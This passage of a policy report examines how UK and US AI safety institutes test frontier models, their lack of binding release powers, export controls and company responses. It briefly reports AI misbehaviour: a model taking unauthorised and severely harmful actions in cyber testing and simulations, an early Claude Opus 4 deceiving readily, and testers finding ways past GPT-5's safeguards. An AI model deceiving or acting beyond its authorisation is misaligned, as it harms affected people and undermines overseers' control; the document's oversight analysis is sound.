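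A related worry is that companies will cooperate less if they expect bad publicity. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an institute's reports can offer it less time, a weaker version of the model, or no access. OpenAI still gave UK AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, after the institute had spent much of the year publishing detailed results on named models. But OpenAI had already given the model its highest danger rating, and UK AISI's findings supported that rating. A report that contradicted a company's own claims would be a harder test of cooperation.

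Testers also need to keep their questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used a different selection, including private tests, and put the model about eight months behind. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the model scored 44%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a well-known public set of science questions, the two were only a point apart.

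Training on the public questions could produce this pattern, but the evidence does not establish that it happened. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a public set of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek may instead have reported only the tests that suited its model. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which reduced its own freedom to choose among them.

An institute can keep its questions private and still publish the result, describe the task in general terms, and release old questions when it retires a test. Public tests are also useful. CAISI checked that it had set up DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly by reproducing the developer's score on the public science questions, which it could not have done if all test questions had been secret.

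The same reasoning partly supports a classified threshold, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But officials could describe the kind of ability that concerns them, as OpenAI does for its "Critical" level, without revealing the tasks or the passing score.

### The case against secrecy

Outside readers can catch mistakes. If UK AISI had published the success rate on Zero Energy without disclosing the setup error, readers would probably have drawn too strong a conclusion.

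Publishing scores also lets outsiders find and ask about small inconsistencies. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, first published six days later. The gap may come from a difference in setup, and it does not affect the main conclusion.

Officials with security clearance can still examine a classified test, other agencies can repeat it, and allied governments may see the findings. This may be the best arrangement available for the most dangerous material, but it works less well when the reviewers answer to the same administration as the testers. Independent specialists could inspect the tests in confidence and publish a judgement on their quality, which would give the public some assurance without revealing the questions.

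After a model's release, an institute could publish a register entry giving the model's name, the dates of the test, the subjects it covered and whether the safeguards were on. This would reveal almost nothing about weapons or company secrets, and it would show how much testing took place before release, which the current totals do not.

Withholding results also deprives people who could use them. Budd argued that CAISI's reports help researchers, and that its work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. A hospital choosing an American model also needs information about security. The company's system card may supply some of it, but the company has an interest in presenting its model favorably.

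Secrecy about the framework also raises a problem of fairness. Companies outside the White House meetings do not know how the government defines a covered model or what it expects from those that submit one. Firms that know the rules can plan a release around the review, and those that become trusted partners can study a powerful model before their competitors do. American allies did not know the rules either, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

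The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside it. A small firm has little to comply with today, and the order lets it ask the government about a particular model. But this answer is only partial, because a firm that is catching up with the leaders must decide on security and release dates long before it has a finished model to ask about. The government could help by publishing the definitions and the procedure while keeping the benchmark classified.

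## Why developers do not have to follow the institutes' advice

Neither Britain nor the United States has a national law that makes a developer wait for a government test before it releases a model. Such a law would need four things: a duty to submit the model, a standard for it to meet, an authority that decides whether it does, and a penalty for releasing it without approval. Medicines law has all four. A company must send the regulator its trial data, the law requires the drug to be safe and effective, the regulator rules on the application, and selling the drug without approval is an offence. Without the penalty, the regulator's refusal would only be advice, and the regulator might never see the riskiest products if companies had no duty to submit them.

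| Needed for a binding regime | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit a model | None; companies give access by agreement | None; companies give access by agreement |
| Standard for release | None; a classified threshold only marks some models as "covered" | None |
| Authority that decides on release | None; the NSA director decides only which models are "covered" | None |
| Penalty for release without approval | None | None |

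American export control is a partial exception, because in June 2026 the government used it to demand a licence for two models already on the market. US states can also pass their own laws. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for a CAISI test.

### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI lacks the power to enforce its advice because it is part of NIST, which writes standards but does not enforce them. A NIST standard becomes compulsory only when another law or a contract adopts it. For example, the law on government computer security requires federal agencies to follow NIST's cryptography standards. Private companies can usually ignore them. NIST describes the centre's agreements with developers as "voluntary", and its list of the centre's tasks does not include approving products or punishing anyone.

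US AISI signed the first agreements in August 2024, in separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements", which left them to decide whether to make any.

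NIST did not state in its announcement whether the memoranda were binding, but Jackson (2024) described them as non-binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The memoranda also did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

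NIST announced its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but again did not publish the texts, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a company must give before a release or how easily either side can withdraw. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying result still chooses what to do about it. NIST also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, so the 2024 announcement may no longer describe what OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to do.

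Some clauses of these agreements, particularly those on confidentiality, may well be enforceable. But even a fully binding contract would differ from regulation, because a company can decline to sign it. A company that broke a promise to give CAISI a model before release might be in breach of contract. CAISI would still have no right to block the model's release unless the company had also agreed to that, and neither announcement includes such a term.

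### Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president or an agency that power. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 imposes no such duties on AI developers. Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" offer their models for review. Under section 3(c), as printed in the Federal Register, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a compulsory system of licences, permits or advance clearance for building new AI models or making them available.

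Section 3(c) of the order only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. It does not forbid a scheme based on another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Donald Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The clause also covers only rules that require a company to get permission before it acts. It arguably does not cover a duty to report test results, or to hand over a model without having to wait for an answer. Section 3 creates no such duty, but 3(c) would be weak protection against a later order that did.

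Developers could not enforce the clause in court either, because the order creates no legal rights against the government. A company that felt forced into the framework would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or broken some other law.

The order has something like two of the four requirements, a standard and an authority. The NSA director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both roles, because no outside expert could catch mistakes. But a mistake would have limited legal effect, because the developer of a "covered" model can decline to share it early and release it the same day without breaching the order. The Congressional Research Service therefore warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part.

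The disclaimer predates the industry's objections to the order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. In May, Trump was about to sign a version that already ruled out mandatory licensing, but he postponed it after prominent technology figures objected. The revision shortened the review period and left the legal position unchanged.

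Critics disagreed about what "voluntary" would mean in practice. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Sanders is right about the text, which compels nothing. Thierer was predicting how officials would behave, and the law firm Ropes & Gray offered a reason to take his prediction seriously. When most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, the framework tends to become the expected standard of care, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

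American courts also use the term "standard of care" in negligence cases. If nearly every leading developer submits its models for testing and one refuses, someone later harmed by that company's model could present the refusal as evidence of carelessness. The company would still have acted lawfully in refusing, but it might have to pay damages.

The strength of this pressure is hard to judge because the framework is unpublished. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose when companies would start using it.

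### The reporting duty of 2023

An earlier order, Executive Order 14110, did place a legal duty on developers (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Joe Biden signed it in October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

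Section 4.2 told the commerce secretary to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A company had to report:

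- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The secretary was to decide which models the duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it could tell early whether it had to report. Under the 2026 order, a developer cannot look up the threshold and may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

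Biden's order met the four requirements only in part. Companies had to submit information, and the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold it, but they did not have to submit the model itself. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had not tested for a risk had no result to disclose. The order also set no standard for release, and nobody in government had the job of approving releases.

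A duty to report is therefore much weaker than a duty to obey. If a company had found in 2024 that its new model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department the result and any measures it had taken. Nothing in section 4.2 would then have stopped it from releasing the model the next day. The report would still have been useful, because officials would have known of the danger and could have looked for another power to use.

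The reporting duty required companies to give the government their own test results, and the 2024 memoranda let US AISI check such results on the models of the two companies that had signed.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a future president could probably bring back a similar duty without asking Congress. A veto over releases would be much harder to base on that law, because forbidding a company to sell a product goes much further than demanding information from it.

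### The White House accord of September 2026

Since the revocation, the federal government has relied mainly on promises. In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

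The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to several, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

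Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the commitments remain voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Unlike in government testing, each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards.

### The British institute and its memoranda

UK AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers created it inside a government department and can fund, rename or move it without a vote in Parliament on its powers. Andy Burnham moved it this way in July 2026. The institute can ask a company for a model and sign an agreement about it, but it has no legal power to demand the model.

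The UK institute's access to models began with a political promise. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of frontier AI and said its developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Neither text is a treaty, and neither specifies which models a company must provide or what should happen if a test goes badly.

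The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is close to a rule about release, except that the company sets the level, measures the risk and decides whether it has kept its promise, with no penalty beyond public criticism. The companies also had to explain how, if at all, they involved governments in assessing risks, so a company could sign without giving any institute access. For example, Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but CAISI tested its GLM-5.2 only after the model was public.

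The government has also signed memoranda with individual companies. The earliest of the three it has published with leading developers is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 13 February 2025. The memorandum states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding". English courts normally presume that a written agreement with a business is meant to bind both sides, but an express statement to the contrary usually overrides that presumption.

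The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. In it, the government and OpenAI agreed to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, but OpenAI did not promise to submit any model.

The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published in December 2025, contains the most specific promise of access. It provides for UK AISI to receive "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models, but it does not define "priority" or state that access must come before release. The institute is not a party to the memorandum. The technology secretary signed for the Crown, and the other party is Google LLC. The memorandum runs for 36 months, so it should last until about December 2028,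 well after the end of the department that negotiated it.

| Government and companies | Date | What the government published | Stated legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Announcement | Not stated |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Full text | Not legally binding |
| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | Full text | Not legally binding |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Full text | Not legally binding |
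| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Announcement | Not stated |

All three British memoranda allow separate binding agreements. The institute may well have signed some, since a company that shares an unreleased model will want enforceable promises about security and secrecy. Such contracts would mainly restrict what the institute can do with the model.

### Export control

The US government does have a power that can take a model off the market, held by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Like CAISI, BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it has a separate role. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. The department had previously used such letters to control sales of advanced chips to China.

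On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic of export restrictions on its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export the models or make them available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

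Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require licences for foreigners of every nationality.

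How far export law can reach depends on what the government treats as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three answers:

- **The weights.** This is the easiest case to make, because the weights are the technology itself. But a user who reaches a model over the internet never receives them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect a company's foreign staff.
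- **Dangerous outputs.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions that a model writes for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking such answers, and a ban on the whole model only if the company's filters could not block them reliably.
- **Any use of the model.** Anthropic understood the letter in this way, and it is the most doubtful reading. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

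In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The government withdrew the controls before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful, which left the question unsettled. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,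 he based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access worldwide.

The letter clearly met two of the four requirements for a binding regime. The Commerce Department decided who could have a licence, and export law punishes violations with heavy fines and prison. Anthropic had to apply for permission, but it did not have to submit its models for a test. The letter also set no standard from which another developer could have learned what level of hacking ability, or what weakness in a model's safeguards, would bring a similar letter. The government did not publish the letter at first, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* argued that private orders of this kind leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

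The episode also weakens the claim that government requests are purely voluntary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in its safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but the facts were unclear. He called on Congress to set standards and a proper process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

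CAISI cannot issue such a letter, but it and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary, so a CAISI finding could lead BIS to issue a binding order. In this case the warning reportedly came from a private company.

### Procurement and British powers

The UK and US governments are also large customers. Either could refuse to buy a model that had not gone through testing, or make testing a condition of a contract. This could persuade a company that wants government work, but it would not stop the company from selling the model to anyone else.

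The harshest American action against a developer came in February 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not over a test result. In June Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic lost military business but kept developing and releasing models, and it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

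Britain has given up some of this leverage in its dealings with Google DeepMind. Under their memorandum, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts, so the government could not reward it with a contract for cooperating, or penalise it for pulling out, without going against that commitment. Ministers can still exclude suppliers on national-security grounds under general procurement law.

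Other British powers are poorly suited to stopping the release of a model. Export law lets ministers control the transfer of sensitive technology out of the country, which could matter for a model developed in Britain, but most of the leading developers are American and run their models elsewhere. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block the purchase of a sensitive company, but not the release of a product. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act, but that law mainly concerns illegal content and the protection of children. A model would not breach it merely by scoring high on a hacking test. To stop an American company from offering a dangerous model to British users, ministers would probably need a new law.

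## What companies have done with findings and requests for access

Developers are free to refuse an institute access to a model or ignore its findings, so the effect of testing depends on what companies choose to do in each case. Some companies have publicised fixes they made after a government test. Some have released models that UK AISI had not examined, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them not to share new models with the British until American agencies had tested them.

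### Repairs after testing

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both acknowledged that government testers had found weaknesses in their products, and both described fixes.

OpenAI's clearest example was ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws by testing the product after release, when people were already using it. Early access had helped CAISI's staff understand the system and probably made the flaws easier to find. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

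UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its filters and how it enforced its rules. UK AISI also found one way past all of GPT-5's layers of protection, and OpenAI released the model while engineers were still working on a repair. The company disclosed this in the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

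Anthropic described a longer collaboration. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, as well as non-public configurations and internal security information, and used their findings to change its defences. One finding led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because fixing that weakness alone would have left similar ones open. Engineers are much more likely to attempt a redesign if they hear of a problem months before a launch than in the final week.

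UK AISI's account is consistent with those of the companies. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". He listed this among the institute's achievements in finding and helping to fix weaknesses, but did not state how many the companies had fixed. He also mentioned 62,000 vulnerabilities found in a project with the security company Gray Swan. That figure appears to count successful attacks on AI agents, and many attacks can exploit the same fault, so developers may have had fewer than 62,000 faults to fix.

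These repairs were a small burden compared with postponing a launch. A company that can close a security hole in a day has good reason to do so, whoever reports it, and many software firms pay strangers for such reports. The 2025 cases are good evidence that developers act on findings when the fix is quick, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the fix meant delaying a launch by three months.

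A finding can also change how a company describes a risk without changing its plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests. Those disclosures presumably include UK AISI's report on its July 2026 testing incident and Anthropic's own. Anthropic released both versions of the model the day it published the card.

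Ticong reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in July. There is little reason to credit UK AISI with this improvement, because the institute noticed the incident only five weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, which left little time to retrain a large model. Anthropic also cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

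### Complaints about access in 2024 and 2025

The first public dispute over access came in April 2024, about six months after the November 2023 Bletchley summit. Politico, citing people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first letting the British institute test them. Anthropic had released new models in March without such a test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing, on its Gemini models.

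Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how these tests might operate. He called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not think companies should have to satisfy a separate body in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

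Anthropic soon changed its practice, and in June 2024 it gave UK AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By December, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1. The April report therefore seems to have described a slow start by these two companies more than a settled refusal, though the joint tests provide no information about Meta.

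The next complaint was against Google, which had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers ran safety checks on its models, including Gemini 2.5.

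The parliamentarians had a good case on disclosure. Signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing risks, and people used the model for weeks before Google published any safety document. Their case on access was weaker, because the commitments did not require a government test before release. Google's reply gave no date for UK AISI's test, so it is unclear whether the test happened early enough to influence the launch or could only have influenced later versions.

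The company had also described the March version as "experimental" and planned to publish its safety information when the model became generally available. If a developer can treat a model in public use as unreleased, a promise to allow tests "before release" has little force. Google's memorandum with the British government, signed that December, does not settle when a model counts as released.

### The White House request of September 2026

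The disputes of 2024 and 2025 were between Britain and the companies. In 2026 the US government became involved too.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Several outlets report that Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release |
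| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed its position |
| 10 November | UK AISI begins testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |

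According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. The Financial Times, the source of the story, reported that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the institute could examine Fable 5.1, the public version, like any other customer. But it could not use that version to measure the model's full abilities in hacking or biology, because the safeguards block much of the relevant work. Anthropic described the pair as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released.

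UK AISI still had access to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, and tested it in the week of its release, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. When asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not explain why Mythos 5.1 had not been submitted. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

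Politico offered an explanation two weeks later. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said this was standing policy for all new frontier models, "because they're American companies".

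One practical reason to test in this order is that if a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, officials may want to repair their own systems before more people can use the model. But UK AISI is part of an allied government, and the two countries' institutes had published a joint test in July. Another joint test would have given both governments the results at the same time.

Anthropic's only public explanation was in its release announcement, which said the company was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, although one of its officials had spoken to Politico anonymously. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access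 to Anthropic's model.

Nobody published the request, so its date and exact terms are unknown, and it is hard to establish that it was why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) presents Anthropic's restriction as a response to a White House order. Anthropic's announcement fits that account, since the company was already discussing access with the government on 1 September. But Politico described a request, and American officials have not cited any law that would have made it an order. Anthropic still had particular reason to comply, because export controls had forced it to switch off two models less than three months earlier.

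The July testing incident is another possible explanation. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber tests afterwards, and UK AISI paused its own highest-risk ones until about the start of October. Either pause could have delayed a test of Mythos 5.1. But the incident does not explain why the White House would make the same request of OpenAI, or why an official would cite the companies' nationality to justify it. The request is therefore the more likely main cause, and the incident may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree.

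The official's claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with earlier events. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI was still able to test it. American agencies may have reviewed that model first. But when the request became public, organisations in the United States had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks, and the British still did not have it. Either the American review continued long after release, or the US government had undisclosed conditions for sharing the model.

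**How many models Britain missed.** In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to the three models launched on 22 September and calls this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The evidence that Britain missed those three is weaker than for Mythos 5.1. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation, and Stan reports only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did. The record therefore establishes that Britain missed one pre-release test and may have missed up to three more.

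On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary, this followed private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and meant UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The earlier reports had not named Google DeepMind as a recipient of the request, so it is unclear whether its models had ever been affected.

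The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the change more cautiously, saying that American developers could now share models with the British early without running afoul of the administration. Developers could still decline. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the administration's reasons remain unknown. Narayan's lobbying may well have mattered, but the claim flatters the minister, and no American official has publicly confirmed it.

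No government announced when access resumed. The earliest firm evidence is UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which began on 10 November, a week before OpenAI published the model's system card. For Anthropic, the evidence is AISI's report of 2 December, which includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI had therefore regained access to OpenAI's unreleased models within about four weeks of the reported reversal, and to Anthropic's within about seven. It is unclear from public accounts whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

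Britain had no obvious legal remedy during the dispute because its published memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic are not legally binding. It regained access, apparently through diplomacy, but had lost the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before release.

### The search for a release delayed on an institute's advice

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is publicly known to have advised a company against releasing a model. No company is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an institute's findings, though several episodes come close.

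GPT-5 is the nearest example of a developer releasing a model against an institute's advice. UK AISI found a serious weakness in the model's safeguards, and OpenAI knew about it when it launched the model. But there is no sign that the institute recommended waiting. It may have thought OpenAI's other protections were enough, or it may have reported the weakness without giving an opinion on the release.

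Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and UK AISI had early access to the model. By the available accounts, the company made the decision itself. The institute may have influenced it in private, but neither side has said so.

The US government has intervened in releases more directly. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 at its release. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen those organisations through their own security programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A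 White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

CNBC's story suggests that a government request can change a release even without a licensing law, but it does not show that CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 and recommended the restriction. The June export controls do not show that CAISI's testing and advice led to government action either, since the warning that led to them reportedly came from a private company.

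The clearest advice against a release came from outside government. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, publicly or within the company, because it engaged in deception so readily. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and released a later version, which it said had largely overcome the problem. The case shows that a developer can publish such advice without revealing anything dangerous. The advice may not have delayed the launch, since Anthropic may never have intended to release the early version.

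The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that the institutes have never given such advice. They report to developers privately, and UK AISI has avoided certifying models as safe or unsafe. Its staff could convey serious concern by describing a weakness in detail and letting the company draw the conclusion. If the company then postponed a launch by two weeks, it could attribute the delay to ordinary engineering problems, and outsiders would not learn the real reason.

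### Which cases become public

Companies have good reason to announce a weakness once they have repaired it, because doing so makes them look responsible and the weakness is then less dangerous to mention. They have much less reason to disclose a finding that they disputed or ignored. Suppose the institutes reported 100 weaknesses and developers repaired 60 of them. If the companies publicised 20 of those repairs and none of the 40 unrepaired weaknesses, every publicly known example would be a success, although the repair rate was 60%.

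The institutes' own accounts do not correct for this, because the institutes also benefit from success stories. UK AISI needs to show ministers that its work is useful, and publicly criticising a developer could endanger its access to models. The Cabinet Office's reply about Mythos 5.1, for example, praised the institute's collaboration with Anthropic when Anthropic had just released a major model without a British test.

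The press learned of the disputes of 2024 and September 2026 largely from unnamed people who knew about them, some of whom probably wanted to put pressure on the companies or on Washington. Reporters also have more reason to cover a refusal than the timely delivery of a model, which usually isn't news, and most of UK AISI's tests have caused no public dispute. A reader who counted only press stories would therefore overestimate how often companies refuse, while one who relied on company announcements would underestimate it.

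Even when a fix is accurately reported, the institute's contribution is somewhat uncertain, because the company's own staff might have found the same weakness soon afterward, or another outside tester might have already reported it. The institute more likely deserves credit when it had access that others lacked, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards.

The institutes could improve this record without describing any weakness. For each year, they could publish how many serious weaknesses they reported, how many the developers repaired before release, and how many they repaired afterward. They could also list the major models they asked to test but did not receive. Publishing only totals across all companies would protect confidential details, though there are so few leading developers that readers might still guess which company had refused.

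## How priorities changed with governments in London and Washington

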